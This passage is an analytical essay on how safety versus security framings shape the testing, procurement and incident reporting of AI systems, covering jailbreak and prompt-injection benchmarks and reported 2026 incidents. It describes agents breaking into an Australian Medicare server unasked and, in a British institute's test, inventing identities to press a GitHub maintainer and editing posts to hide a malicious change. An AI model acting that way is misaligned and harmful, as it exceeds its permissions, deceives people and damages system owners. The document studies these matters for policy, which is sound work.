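The US Defense Department had a system safety standard for the equipment it buys long before it bought language models. The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, starts from hazards, as IEC 61508 does. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the result would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how probable it is, from improbable to frequent. Together, the two ratings determine whether the risk is low, medium, serious or high.

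A driverless supply truck could run over a soldier, and the standard classes any hazard that could kill as catastrophic. The risk is high if engineers expect the accident to happen occasionally, serious if better brakes make it remote, and medium if they can make it improbable. The standard tells engineers to design the hazard out if they can, then to add safety devices, then warnings, and to rely on training and procedures last. Someone must formally accept any remaining risk, and the greater the risk, the more senior that person must be.

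Software gets different treatment here too. Its grade depends on the severity of the hazard and on how much control the software has. For a hazard that could kill, the grades are:

| What the truck's software does | Grade (1 is strictest) |
|---|---|
| Steers, and nobody could intervene in time | 1 |
| Steers, but a person or a separate device has time to stop the truck | 1 |
| Gives commands that someone else must complete, with independent backups | 2 |
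| Only gives the driver information to help with decisions | 3 |

Grade 1 requires the contractor to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test the software in depth for safety. A neural network that steers a truck has learned its behaviour from examples, so an engineer can learn little about when it will swerve by reading its code. The standard doesn't forbid such a truck, but if the contractor leaves out the grade 1 work, the hazard counts as a high risk and a senior official has to accept it by name.

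### Khlaaf and Myers West

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of AI Now argue that AI companies are displacing this tradition. They apply the direction test, using "safety" in the engineer's sense of stopping a system from endangering its surroundings.

Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that nobody can call a technology safe without first settling how much risk society will accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. Experts could measure the risk, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide how much was acceptable.

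Khlaaf and Myers West say that no one has set such a threshold for AI, and that companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own instead. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which means keeping respected terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changing what the terms require. They argue that talk of an arms race with China and of human extinction then serves to justify using AI quickly in the armed forces, at lower standards than other equipment has to meet. The result would be weapons and planning tools that fail unpredictably and that an enemy can exploit. They also reject the argument that a model only needs to match the average human, since AI fails in ways people don't. In its summary of the paper, the AI Now Institute calls tests of what a model can do "a weak substitute" for checking whether a system is fit for its purpose.

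Researchers who do such tests have a reasonable answer. I know of no full reply from them, so I pieced this one together from what they and the standards bodies have written.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 found that for some trained models, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough, so a buyer who accepts only traditional safety methods may have no way to assess those models. A hazard analysis also starts from a defined use, while a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. Testing such a model for the ability to deceive its operators, or to help someone build a weapon, can reveal hazards that an analysis of a single use, such as operating a truck, would not include.

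Some AI safety organisations have also asked for stricter military testing. In *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, welcomed section 1533 and its standardised assessments as close to its own priorities. This makes it hard to argue that the field in general wants lower standards. The June directive is also a simpler explanation for the hurry to deploy, because it instructed agencies to move faster without relying on borrowed vocabulary.

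A test can show that a model deceived its operators in 3 of 100 trials, but not whether that rate is acceptable in a system that recommends targets. MIL-STD-882E requires a named official to decide that. Testing is compatible with the standard, since a programme could record a dangerous ability as a hazard and rate it like any other. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest where a buyer accepts a developer's test results without rating the hazard.

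### Keeping out Chinese models

Buyers can also reject a model because of where it comes from, without testing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1532 bans Chinese AI at the Pentagon. Some members of Congress want to keep such models out of other parts of government too.

GSA's clause also limits foreign control. Will notes that it relaxes those limits for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data, but not for models with only their weights published. The clause does not cover AI that contractors use only internally. A ban that included such tools would reach much further, even to the coding assistants that contractors' programmers use.

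These are security requirements, and there is a sound reason for them. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase may never find the fault. Buyers who exclude suppliers that a hostile government could pressure don't have to search for such faults. But buyers can learn little from a model's origin about how it behaves in use. A ban on Chinese AI would exclude a Chinese model that gives correct drug doses but allow an American one that invents them.

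Such a ban is also hard to check, because agencies often buy AI through resellers and software companies. OMB warns in M-26-04 that suppliers further from the original developer tend to have less information about a model. A contractor might not know which model is inside a tool it has licensed. To comply, it would have to trace the weights back to their origin through every company that had modified them, which it could do without testing the model's behavior.

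## How does the choice of concept change what is tested?

Buyers who test a model's behaviour have to decide which inputs to try. Those testing for safety collect inputs like the ones the system will receive in normal use and count how often it fails. Those testing for security look for the most damaging input they can find, and change their approach when an attack fails. A safety test produces a failure rate, while a security test produces a list of attacks that worked and some idea of how hard they were to find.

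Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* with a fault that ordinary users trigger one time in a million, but that an attacker who knows about it may be able to trigger every time.

People who test for safety don't automatically test for security, or vice versa. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues add that Congress had to make this a legal requirement in 2022.

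### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a bank tests a chatbot on 3,000 customer questions, chosen at random, and it never reveals one customer's details to another. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. (A shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.)

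Now suppose a thief gets 5,000 tries, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the thief has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

| True failure rate | Chance that the bank sees 3,000 clean answers | Chance that the thief succeeds in 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 97% | 5% |

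The bank can't tell from its clean result which row it is in. To be 95% confident that it is in the bottom row or better, it would need about 300,000 clean trials.

The bank's side of the calculation assumes that the test questions resemble later ones, that the trials are independent, and that the testers notice every failure. The thief's side assumes that every try is equally likely to succeed and that any failure is useful to the thief. The last assumption may overstate the thief's chances, because the thief may want one particular customer's details. The bank can also prevent anyone from making 5,000 tries by locking an account after a few strange requests.

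In other ways, a real attacker does better than the calculation suggests. The imaginary thief asks questions at random, but an adaptive attacker reads each refusal, rewords the request and copies methods that worked for other people. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it until someone fixes the fault. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that many models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so even repeating a prompt may work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that testing an attack over several attempts may give more realistic results than a single try. It also advises testers to adapt their attacks, since a system that resists known attacks may have other weaknesses.

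The failure rate matters even if no thief appears. If customers ask 100,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.1% means about 100 leaks a day. Experts who attack the chatbot for a week may not discover this, because they would be looking for clever attacks rather than asking ordinary questions.

### Stop signs and snow

Researchers in image recognition had to deal with this difference before chatbots were common. In dozens of papers, they proposed defences against image changes too small for people to notice, and tested them in much the same way, by letting an attack program alter random photos within a small limit and counting the wrong labels.

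In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which real attacker this test represented. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible, and found no compelling example. Pirates who stream a boxing match, for instance, have to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers don't mind if the picture is obviously cropped.

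A common example in the papers was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues observed that it would be easier to knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of AI and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a carmaker has to prepare for missing signs anyway. That safety measure would also protect against an attack that the standard security test left out.

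Nobody had broken one leading defence for programs that read handwritten digits under the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues then tried a crude attack on it, drawing a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before the program misread a digit was six. The defence's earlier score may have been correct for an attacker who could make only tiny changes, but it gave little indication of how the defence would perform against one who could draw a line.

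Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker keeps submitting unaltered, ordinary pictures until the program makes a mistake, as the bank's imaginary thief does. Many published defences made programs slightly worse at recognising ordinary pictures, and so easier to beat this way. Attackers who search for errors can do far better than those who try inputs at random. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors although fewer than one random input in 100 million caused one. At that rate, 5,000 random tries would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding any.

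Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a separate test for ordinary disturbances. They took a standard collection of photos and added 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, fog and motion blur, each at five strengths. If x is a photo, y its correct label and f(x) the program's answer, their definitions amount to this:

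- **Robustness to ordinary damage** is the average, over kinds of damage c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Common kinds count for more than rare ones.
- **Robustness to attack** is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y for any change δ within a set limit. The attacker chooses δ to suit the program.

Programs had become much better at recognising clean photos. AlexNet, from 2012, got 43.5% of them wrong, and the later ResNet-50 got 23.9%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra errors caused by damage to the photos had hardly changed. Their overall score gives all 15 kinds of damage equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often a program would fail on any real road. A carmaker in Norway, for example, would have to give snow more weight than one in Spain.

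They also tested a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already broken. On small images, a program trained with it still changed its answer between two nearly identical pictures 41% less often. A team that tested only against attackers would probably have discarded it.

In a calculation that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the same defence was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time, because it made the program somewhat less accurate on unaltered photos. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argued for choosing defences by estimating how often a system will face an attacker.

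Qi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and this training can protect the many people who never attempt a jailbreak, even though critics sometimes treat a successful jailbreak as proof that it is useless. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend judging such measures separately with and without an attacker.

### AILuminate, with and without attacks

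MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that runs AI benchmarks, publishes separate tests of this kind for chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. Developers can practise on half of its 24,000 prompts. MLCommons uses the other half for official grading and keeps it secret so that developers can't train their models on it. A group of AI models judges the answers, and people check a small share.

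This is a safety test, but all its prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable people. Some ask plainly for something harmful, and others add a simple excuse, such as that the user is a safety researcher. Every category gets the same number of prompts, however often real users ask about it. As with China's chatbot tests, the result can't show how often an ordinary customer will get a harmful answer.

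In the specialised advice category, judges check whether medical, legal, financial or election advice comes with a disclaimer, but not whether it is correct. A chatbot can therefore pass after recommending the wrong dose of a drug if it adds that the user should consult a doctor, and would fail for giving the right dose without that sentence. A hospital would need a test that gives more weight to correctness than to disclaimers.

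*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presents the companion benchmark, an October 2025 draft that tests resistance to jailbreaks. The benchmark sends a model 1,200 of the safety prompts unchanged, then sends versions disguised with publicly known techniques, such as role-play or translation. The "Resilience Gap" is the difference between the shares of acceptable answers to the two sets. For example, a model that answers acceptably 95% of the time without an attack and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points.

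They tried this on 39 text models, whose names they withheld:

| Change in grade under attack | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Down one grade | 29 |
| Down two grades | 6 |

No model scored better under attack than without it. Five of the six that fell two grades went from "Good" to "Poor", the lowest grade. A buyer who looked only at the safety grades could have chosen one of those five over a "Fair" model that held up better under attack. MLCommons calls its page on the benchmarks *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, but one round of results can show only that a gap exists.

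The jailbreak benchmark still scores models like a safety test, by averaging over a fixed set of attacks. If a hypothetical model faced ten attacks on each of the 1,200 requests and gave way to 120 of the 12,000, it would have resisted 99% of the attacks. But if the 120 successes all concerned different requests, an attacker willing to try all ten methods could get an answer to one request in ten. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grades don't measure risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

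Using a fixed set of attacks, rather than adapting them to each model, makes results easier to compare because every model faces the same test. But a model may do well because its developers have already dealt with the public attacks.

The grading is also rough. On answers that people had already judged, the AI judge passed 17.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly failed 29.7% of the harmless ones. Goel and colleagues accept that this is too inaccurate for a finished benchmark, but found the judge consistent enough to compare models. The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1% unsafe answers, or one across the 1,200 plain prompts. If the judge wrongly fails harmless answers at anything like the rate above, even a perfect model would almost certainly miss that grade. The other grades compare a model's failures with those of a reference model, so "Good" means a model is about as safe as its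 competitors. Unlike a SIL, it doesn't mean the failure rate is tolerable.

### The US centre's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models focus on what the models can do and how well they resist attackers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow hidden instructions in a prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking.

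The DeepSeek evaluation also covered price, popularity and how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. None of its main findings covers how often an agent does damage when nobody is attacking it, such as by deleting the wrong files. A company whose staff use the agent on their own documents might care more about such accidents than about hijacking.

The evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, separates its subjects more clearly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has sections on general abilities, hacking abilities, agent security, and safeguards against misuse. The tests of security and safeguards included these:

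| What CAISI tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hijacking with the best of 31 public attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with attacks that a program developed for each model | GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than other downloadable models, but not as long as closed American ones |
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without public jailbreaks | It refused most of them |
| 10 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack | It never refused |
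| Sensitive questions about biology | It answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

The hijacking results depend heavily on the attacker, and the top row alone could suggest that nobody can hijack GLM-5.2. The refusals are similarly hard to interpret, because the model mostly rejected requests with a stated criminal purpose but helped with the same kind of work when none was stated.

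Thirty requests is also a small number. Even if a model refused all of them, the bank's calculation would show only that it complies less than about 10% of the time. That calculation also requires a random sample, and testers wrote this list. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI ran its own copy and warns that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results.

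Some evaluations are narrower. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on how well another Chinese model can hack. Such a test measures how much a model could help an attacker or a defender. A buyer can't tell from a high score whether the model makes dangerous mistakes or whether outsiders can hijack it.

CAISI's instructions explain these choices better than confusion between "safety" and "security" does. NIST notes that President Trump's AI action plan directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models, and that the centre's tasks include looking for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence". The DeepSeek evaluation covers both. An office that still had "safety" in its name would probably have run much the same tests if given the same instructions.

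Another way to report security is to estimate what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four American models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 that worked across many requests.

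Measuring security by the price of an attack resembles IEC 62443, which grades protection by the attacker's skill and resources. A price is more useful than a failure rate for judging which criminals can afford an attack. If each of the bank thief's 5,000 tries cost one cent, the attack would cost $50. But the estimate depends on what the testers thought of trying, and someone may publish a cheaper method the next day.

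### What does "red teaming" mean?

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it for tests in which people try to break into a client's systems. AI developers then applied it more broadly, to tests in which people talk to a model and try to get offensive, false or dangerous answers, whether or not a real attacker would want them.

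The term "red-teaming" is now commonly used for both security tests and safety tests. CAISI's "automated red-teaming" is a program that searches for attacks suited to one model, which is a security test. But Qi and colleagues describe companies that collect red-team prompts and train a model to refuse them, which treats the prompts as a fixed sample of harmful requests, as in a safety test. Ghosh and colleagues wrote their rules for judging answers partly for "red teamers", although their benchmark leaves out expert attackers. The White House budget office uses the term for finding political bias.

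The meanings probably merged because the work looks the same. In each case, someone types messages to a model and records the bad answers. Attackers can also be hard to tell from ordinary users. Rescorla notes that chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, so ordinary users learn to try again. A customer who rewords a question five times to get a recipe for rat poison may look just like an attacker in the records.

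Suppose a company reports that 2% of its red team's 10,000 attempts produced harmful answers. If the team was trying to cause harm, ordinary users will probably get harmful answers far less than 2% of the time. If the team sent typical customer questions, 2% may be a fair estimate for customers but much too low for a skilled attacker. Even at 2% per try, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

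A test that finds no harmful answers is ambiguous. The model may be robust, or the testers may have worked through a list of questions without changing any of them after a refusal. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how the testers chose their inputs, whether they could adapt them and how long they kept trying. The reader also needs to know whether the developer's filters were on, because a model can do much better with a filter than in another company's product without one.

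### Harms that are slow or hard to see

Some harms involve no attacker and don't appear in any single answer. A chatbot might agree a little too readily with a lonely user who believes the neighbours are spying on them. Each reply could be polite and follow every rule, while over six months the user could grow more certain of the belief and stop seeing friends. Ghosh and colleagues exclude long conversations and the "cumulative effects of repeated interactions" from their safety benchmark. A security team has little reason to look for this harm either, because nobody is attacking the chatbot.

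Overreliance is another example. Qi and colleagues mention lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Testers can count how many cases a model invents, but the harm also depends on whether the lawyer checks them. A more accurate model could increase the harm for a time. If it invents one case in 1,000 instead of one in 20, its users may stop checking, and each remaining false case is more likely to reach a judge.

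Unfair treatment can also be impossible to detect from a single result. A rejected job applicant may have been unsuitable, so testers have to compare many similar applicants from different groups. Fairness researchers have methods for this, but those methods developed largely outside both safety engineering and computer security. Ghosh and colleagues list bias as a possible addition to later versions of AILuminate.

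Slow harm is the hardest of these to test before release. Researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot, much as in a drug trial. By the time they had an answer, the company might already have replaced the model.

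## When an AI agent breaks into a system unasked, which kind of failure is it?

The tests for safety and security both assume that any attacker is a person. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into other people's systems without being asked. The owner of a hacked system may see this as an attack, while the agent's developer may see it as a malfunction.

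### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

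The agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. The email reported a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used. It went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

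In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the company also admitted it should have told the government sooner.

The wording of the email may have caused a few days' delay. It reported a vulnerability in the website, as a helpful stranger would have, so staff followed their usual routine of checking that the weakness was real and starting to fix it. An email headed "our model broke into your server" might have reached ministers sooner. But the wording can't explain the 29 days before OpenAI sent anything.

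### The British test

The other incident began during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

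On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It had looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

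AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs and found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, so the one-in-five figure is not a failure rate like those in IEC 61508. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts.

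The institute accepts part of the blame. Some of its instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

### Four points of view

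The answers to the intent and direction tests depend on who is asking:

| Who is asking | Did anyone mean the harm? | Which way did the harm go? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, it wanted research on medical spending. **Safety** | From its agent to the outside. **Safety** |
| Services Australia | No, it first heard of the breach from OpenAI, which named a model as the cause. **Safety** | From outside into its server. **Security** |
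| AISI | No, it had set an exercise. **Safety** | From its laboratory to the outside. **Safety** |
| The maintainer on GitHub | It looked that way, with strangers pushing malicious code. **Security, then safety** | From outside into the project. **Security** |

Under the direction test, the victim and the party whose agent broke in classify the same incident in opposite ways, because each draws the boundary around its own system. They can agree under the intent test, but only once the victim knows who or what was responsible. Services Australia learned this from the email that reported the breach, but the maintainer on GitHub had to decide about the code without knowing.

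The table's answers also rest on the assumption that only people can intend harm. If the agent's own plans count as intent, the answers in the middle column change to "security". There is some case for counting them, since a court would readily infer intent from a person who invented false identities and then cleaned up the evidence. However, the agent may have thought it was in a game. AISI cannot say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted.

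Defenders can leave the question of intent open, because an agent that tries one website, fails and moves to the next behaves like an adaptive attacker. But the agent complicates how security teams usually start, which is by asking who would want to attack them. IEC 62443 also grades attackers partly by motivation. Few people have a motive to break into a website of medical statistics. The agent broke in because the website might contain an answer it was looking for, not because it had a grudge against Services Australia or something to sell.

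Officials have mostly used the language of both safety and security. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set up a review of the breach, and its *Terms of Reference* describe "mis-aligned activity" that resulted in "a cyber incident". OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated database entry on another case, similarly mentions "security risks from malfunctioning autonomous AI agents". Both descriptions place the cause in the model and the effect in someone else's computer. Britain's AISI divided its follow-up work the same way in October, publishing one post on making its test environment more secure and another on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

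### Can anyone be guilty?

Describing cause and effect separately works well in a report, but criminal liability often depends on intent. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). Under the country's Criminal Code, however, accessing restricted data is an offence only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and OpenAI appears to have learned of the access weeks later.

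The government's review therefore proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Britain and Australia already have such an offence for bribery, which makes a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. A similar offence for AI would shift the focus from anyone's intent to the company's precautions, which a safety inspector would also ask about after an explosion.

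### Who has to tell whom?

Reporting rules depend less on intent. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure of personal data, so a laptop left on a train can count as much as a hacked server. Cyber and data-breach rules mainly concern what happened to the data or service, and they require whoever held the data or ran the service to report it. AI laws put that duty on the developer or provider, and most require a report only after serious harm.

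| Rule and start date | What triggers it | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2018 | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | 72 hours |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity), 2024 | A significant incident in an important service | The operator tells the national cyber authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month |
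| Australia's Privacy Act, 2018 for this duty | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | The agency or company holding it tells the privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The provider of a high-risk system tells the market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or widespread cases |
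| EU AI Act, Article 55, 2025 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider tells the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay". The Code of Practice says 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, 24 hours to a suitable authority |
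| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | The developer tells an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |

Article 73 formally applied from August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk.

California's SB 53, which covers models trained with very large amounts of computing power, uses "safety" in a wide sense. A critical safety incident is any of these:

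- Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person is injured or killed as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in an incident where a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.
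- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this don't count.

The first item is a security incident and the third is a safety incident. Lawmakers distinguished the two by giving each its own item, but they put both under one heading and sent both to one office. The injury threshold has more effect than the word "safety". If spies copied a leading model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not fit the first item, although most security specialists would consider it an emergency.

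### Running the Medicare breach through the rules

Services Australia knows the Privacy Act's reporting rules well, having reported 89 notifiable data breaches in 2024–25, according to the national audit office (ANAO). But those rules cover only breaches involving personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached any. If OpenAI's account is right, Services Australia did not have to report the incident under the Act.

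If the website had instead belonged to a health agency in Ireland, the GDPR would give the same result. NIS2 would require the agency to report a significant incident, but this one probably wouldn't qualify, because the intruder read some internal files and created one small test file without disrupting anything. Article 73 of the AI Act would not apply even after 2027, because a general research agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

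Article 55 fits the facts better, since the Code of Practice mentions cyberattacks by name. But the AI Act excludes research and testing on models that haven't reached the market, and OpenAI says the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes running an agent on the open internet.

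California's law, SB 53, has no such difficulty, because it covers a developer's internal use of its models. But OpenAI would not have to report this breach within 15 days, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around a government website's controls, not OpenAI's. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and those might mention a breach like this one. The result would be the same under New York's law once it applies.

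The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 might well have covered the Medicare breach. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident, provided it showed an increased risk of very serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers then agreed to bring the act closer to California's, and the amended version dropped that phrase but kept the word "safety". The gap therefore comes from a political decision to match another state's law.

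Even where one of the AI laws applies, it requires the developer to report to a regulator, but not to tell the owner of the computer its agent broke into. For Services Australia, news of the break-in was the most useful information anyone had.

The deadlines also depend on when the developer finds out. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have run out on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both well before OpenAI's email. But the records of the breach had been on OpenAI's computers since June. If an incident counts as discovered only when somebody reads the records, a company that seldom checks them will have few incidents to report. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*, on a German wiki that an OpenAI agent hacked, similarly criticises a provider that decides for itself when the time limit starts.

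The same rules also don't cover the British incident, but for different reasons. The agent deceived a stranger on GitHub, while California's law covers only deception of the developer. AISI discovered the incident, but it doesn't develop or sell the models, so none of the AI laws in the table required it to report anything. It still told GitHub, contacted the other people affected, and published a detailed account within weeks.

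### When several duties apply at once

A more harmful incident could create the opposite problem, with several reporting duties applying at once. For example, an agent like OpenAI's, running on a model already on sale in Europe, might wipe a Dublin hospital's records in 2027, and a patient might die because doctors can't see an allergy warning. The hospital would have to send a warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and a notification within 72 hours under the GDPR, which counts losing personal data as a breach even if nobody copies it. The developer would have to report to the AI Office, to New York and, because SB 53 doesn't say where the victim must be, to California. If the agent was part of a high-risk system and the rules for such systems had started to apply, that system's provider would also have to report under Article 73.

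The company that made the hospital's software might also have to file a report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report a vulnerability within 24 hours if a "malicious actor" has exploited it. It is unclear whether an agent that was trying to complete its assigned task counts as one. The manufacturer would be wise to report the vulnerability anyway, because people will exploit it once they hear of it.

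Even with five or six reports, investigators could still lack facts. The hospital can describe what happened on its server, but only the developer has the agent's instructions and the record of its steps. Before these incidents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes were inadequate for understanding what agents do, and that investigators need structured information such as the user's prompts. A cyber authority is unlikely to request prompts on its form, because human intruders don't act on them.

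### What Australia plans to do

Australia's review addressed the missing reporting duty, and its terms of reference listed three kinds of event that might need reporting: "AI-driven cyber-incidents", "AI-identified cyber vulnerabilities" and "cyber-related AI safety incidents". The Medicare breach could count as all three, since an agent carried it out, found a weakness along the way and was not doing what its developer wanted.

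On 10 November 2026, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation could follow in 2027.

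The recommendation calls for AI safety reporting, while The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes mandatory reporting of "AI security breaches". If the law followed the newspaper's wording, a company might not have to report an agent that deceived the company's staff but never broke into anyone else's computer. The recommendation's wording would cover that agent, as well as the Medicare breach, whether or not the breach had hurt anyone. It would also cover many trivial cases, because agents often do small things their users didn't want. The drafters will therefore have to decide how bad misaligned behaviour must be before a company has to report it.

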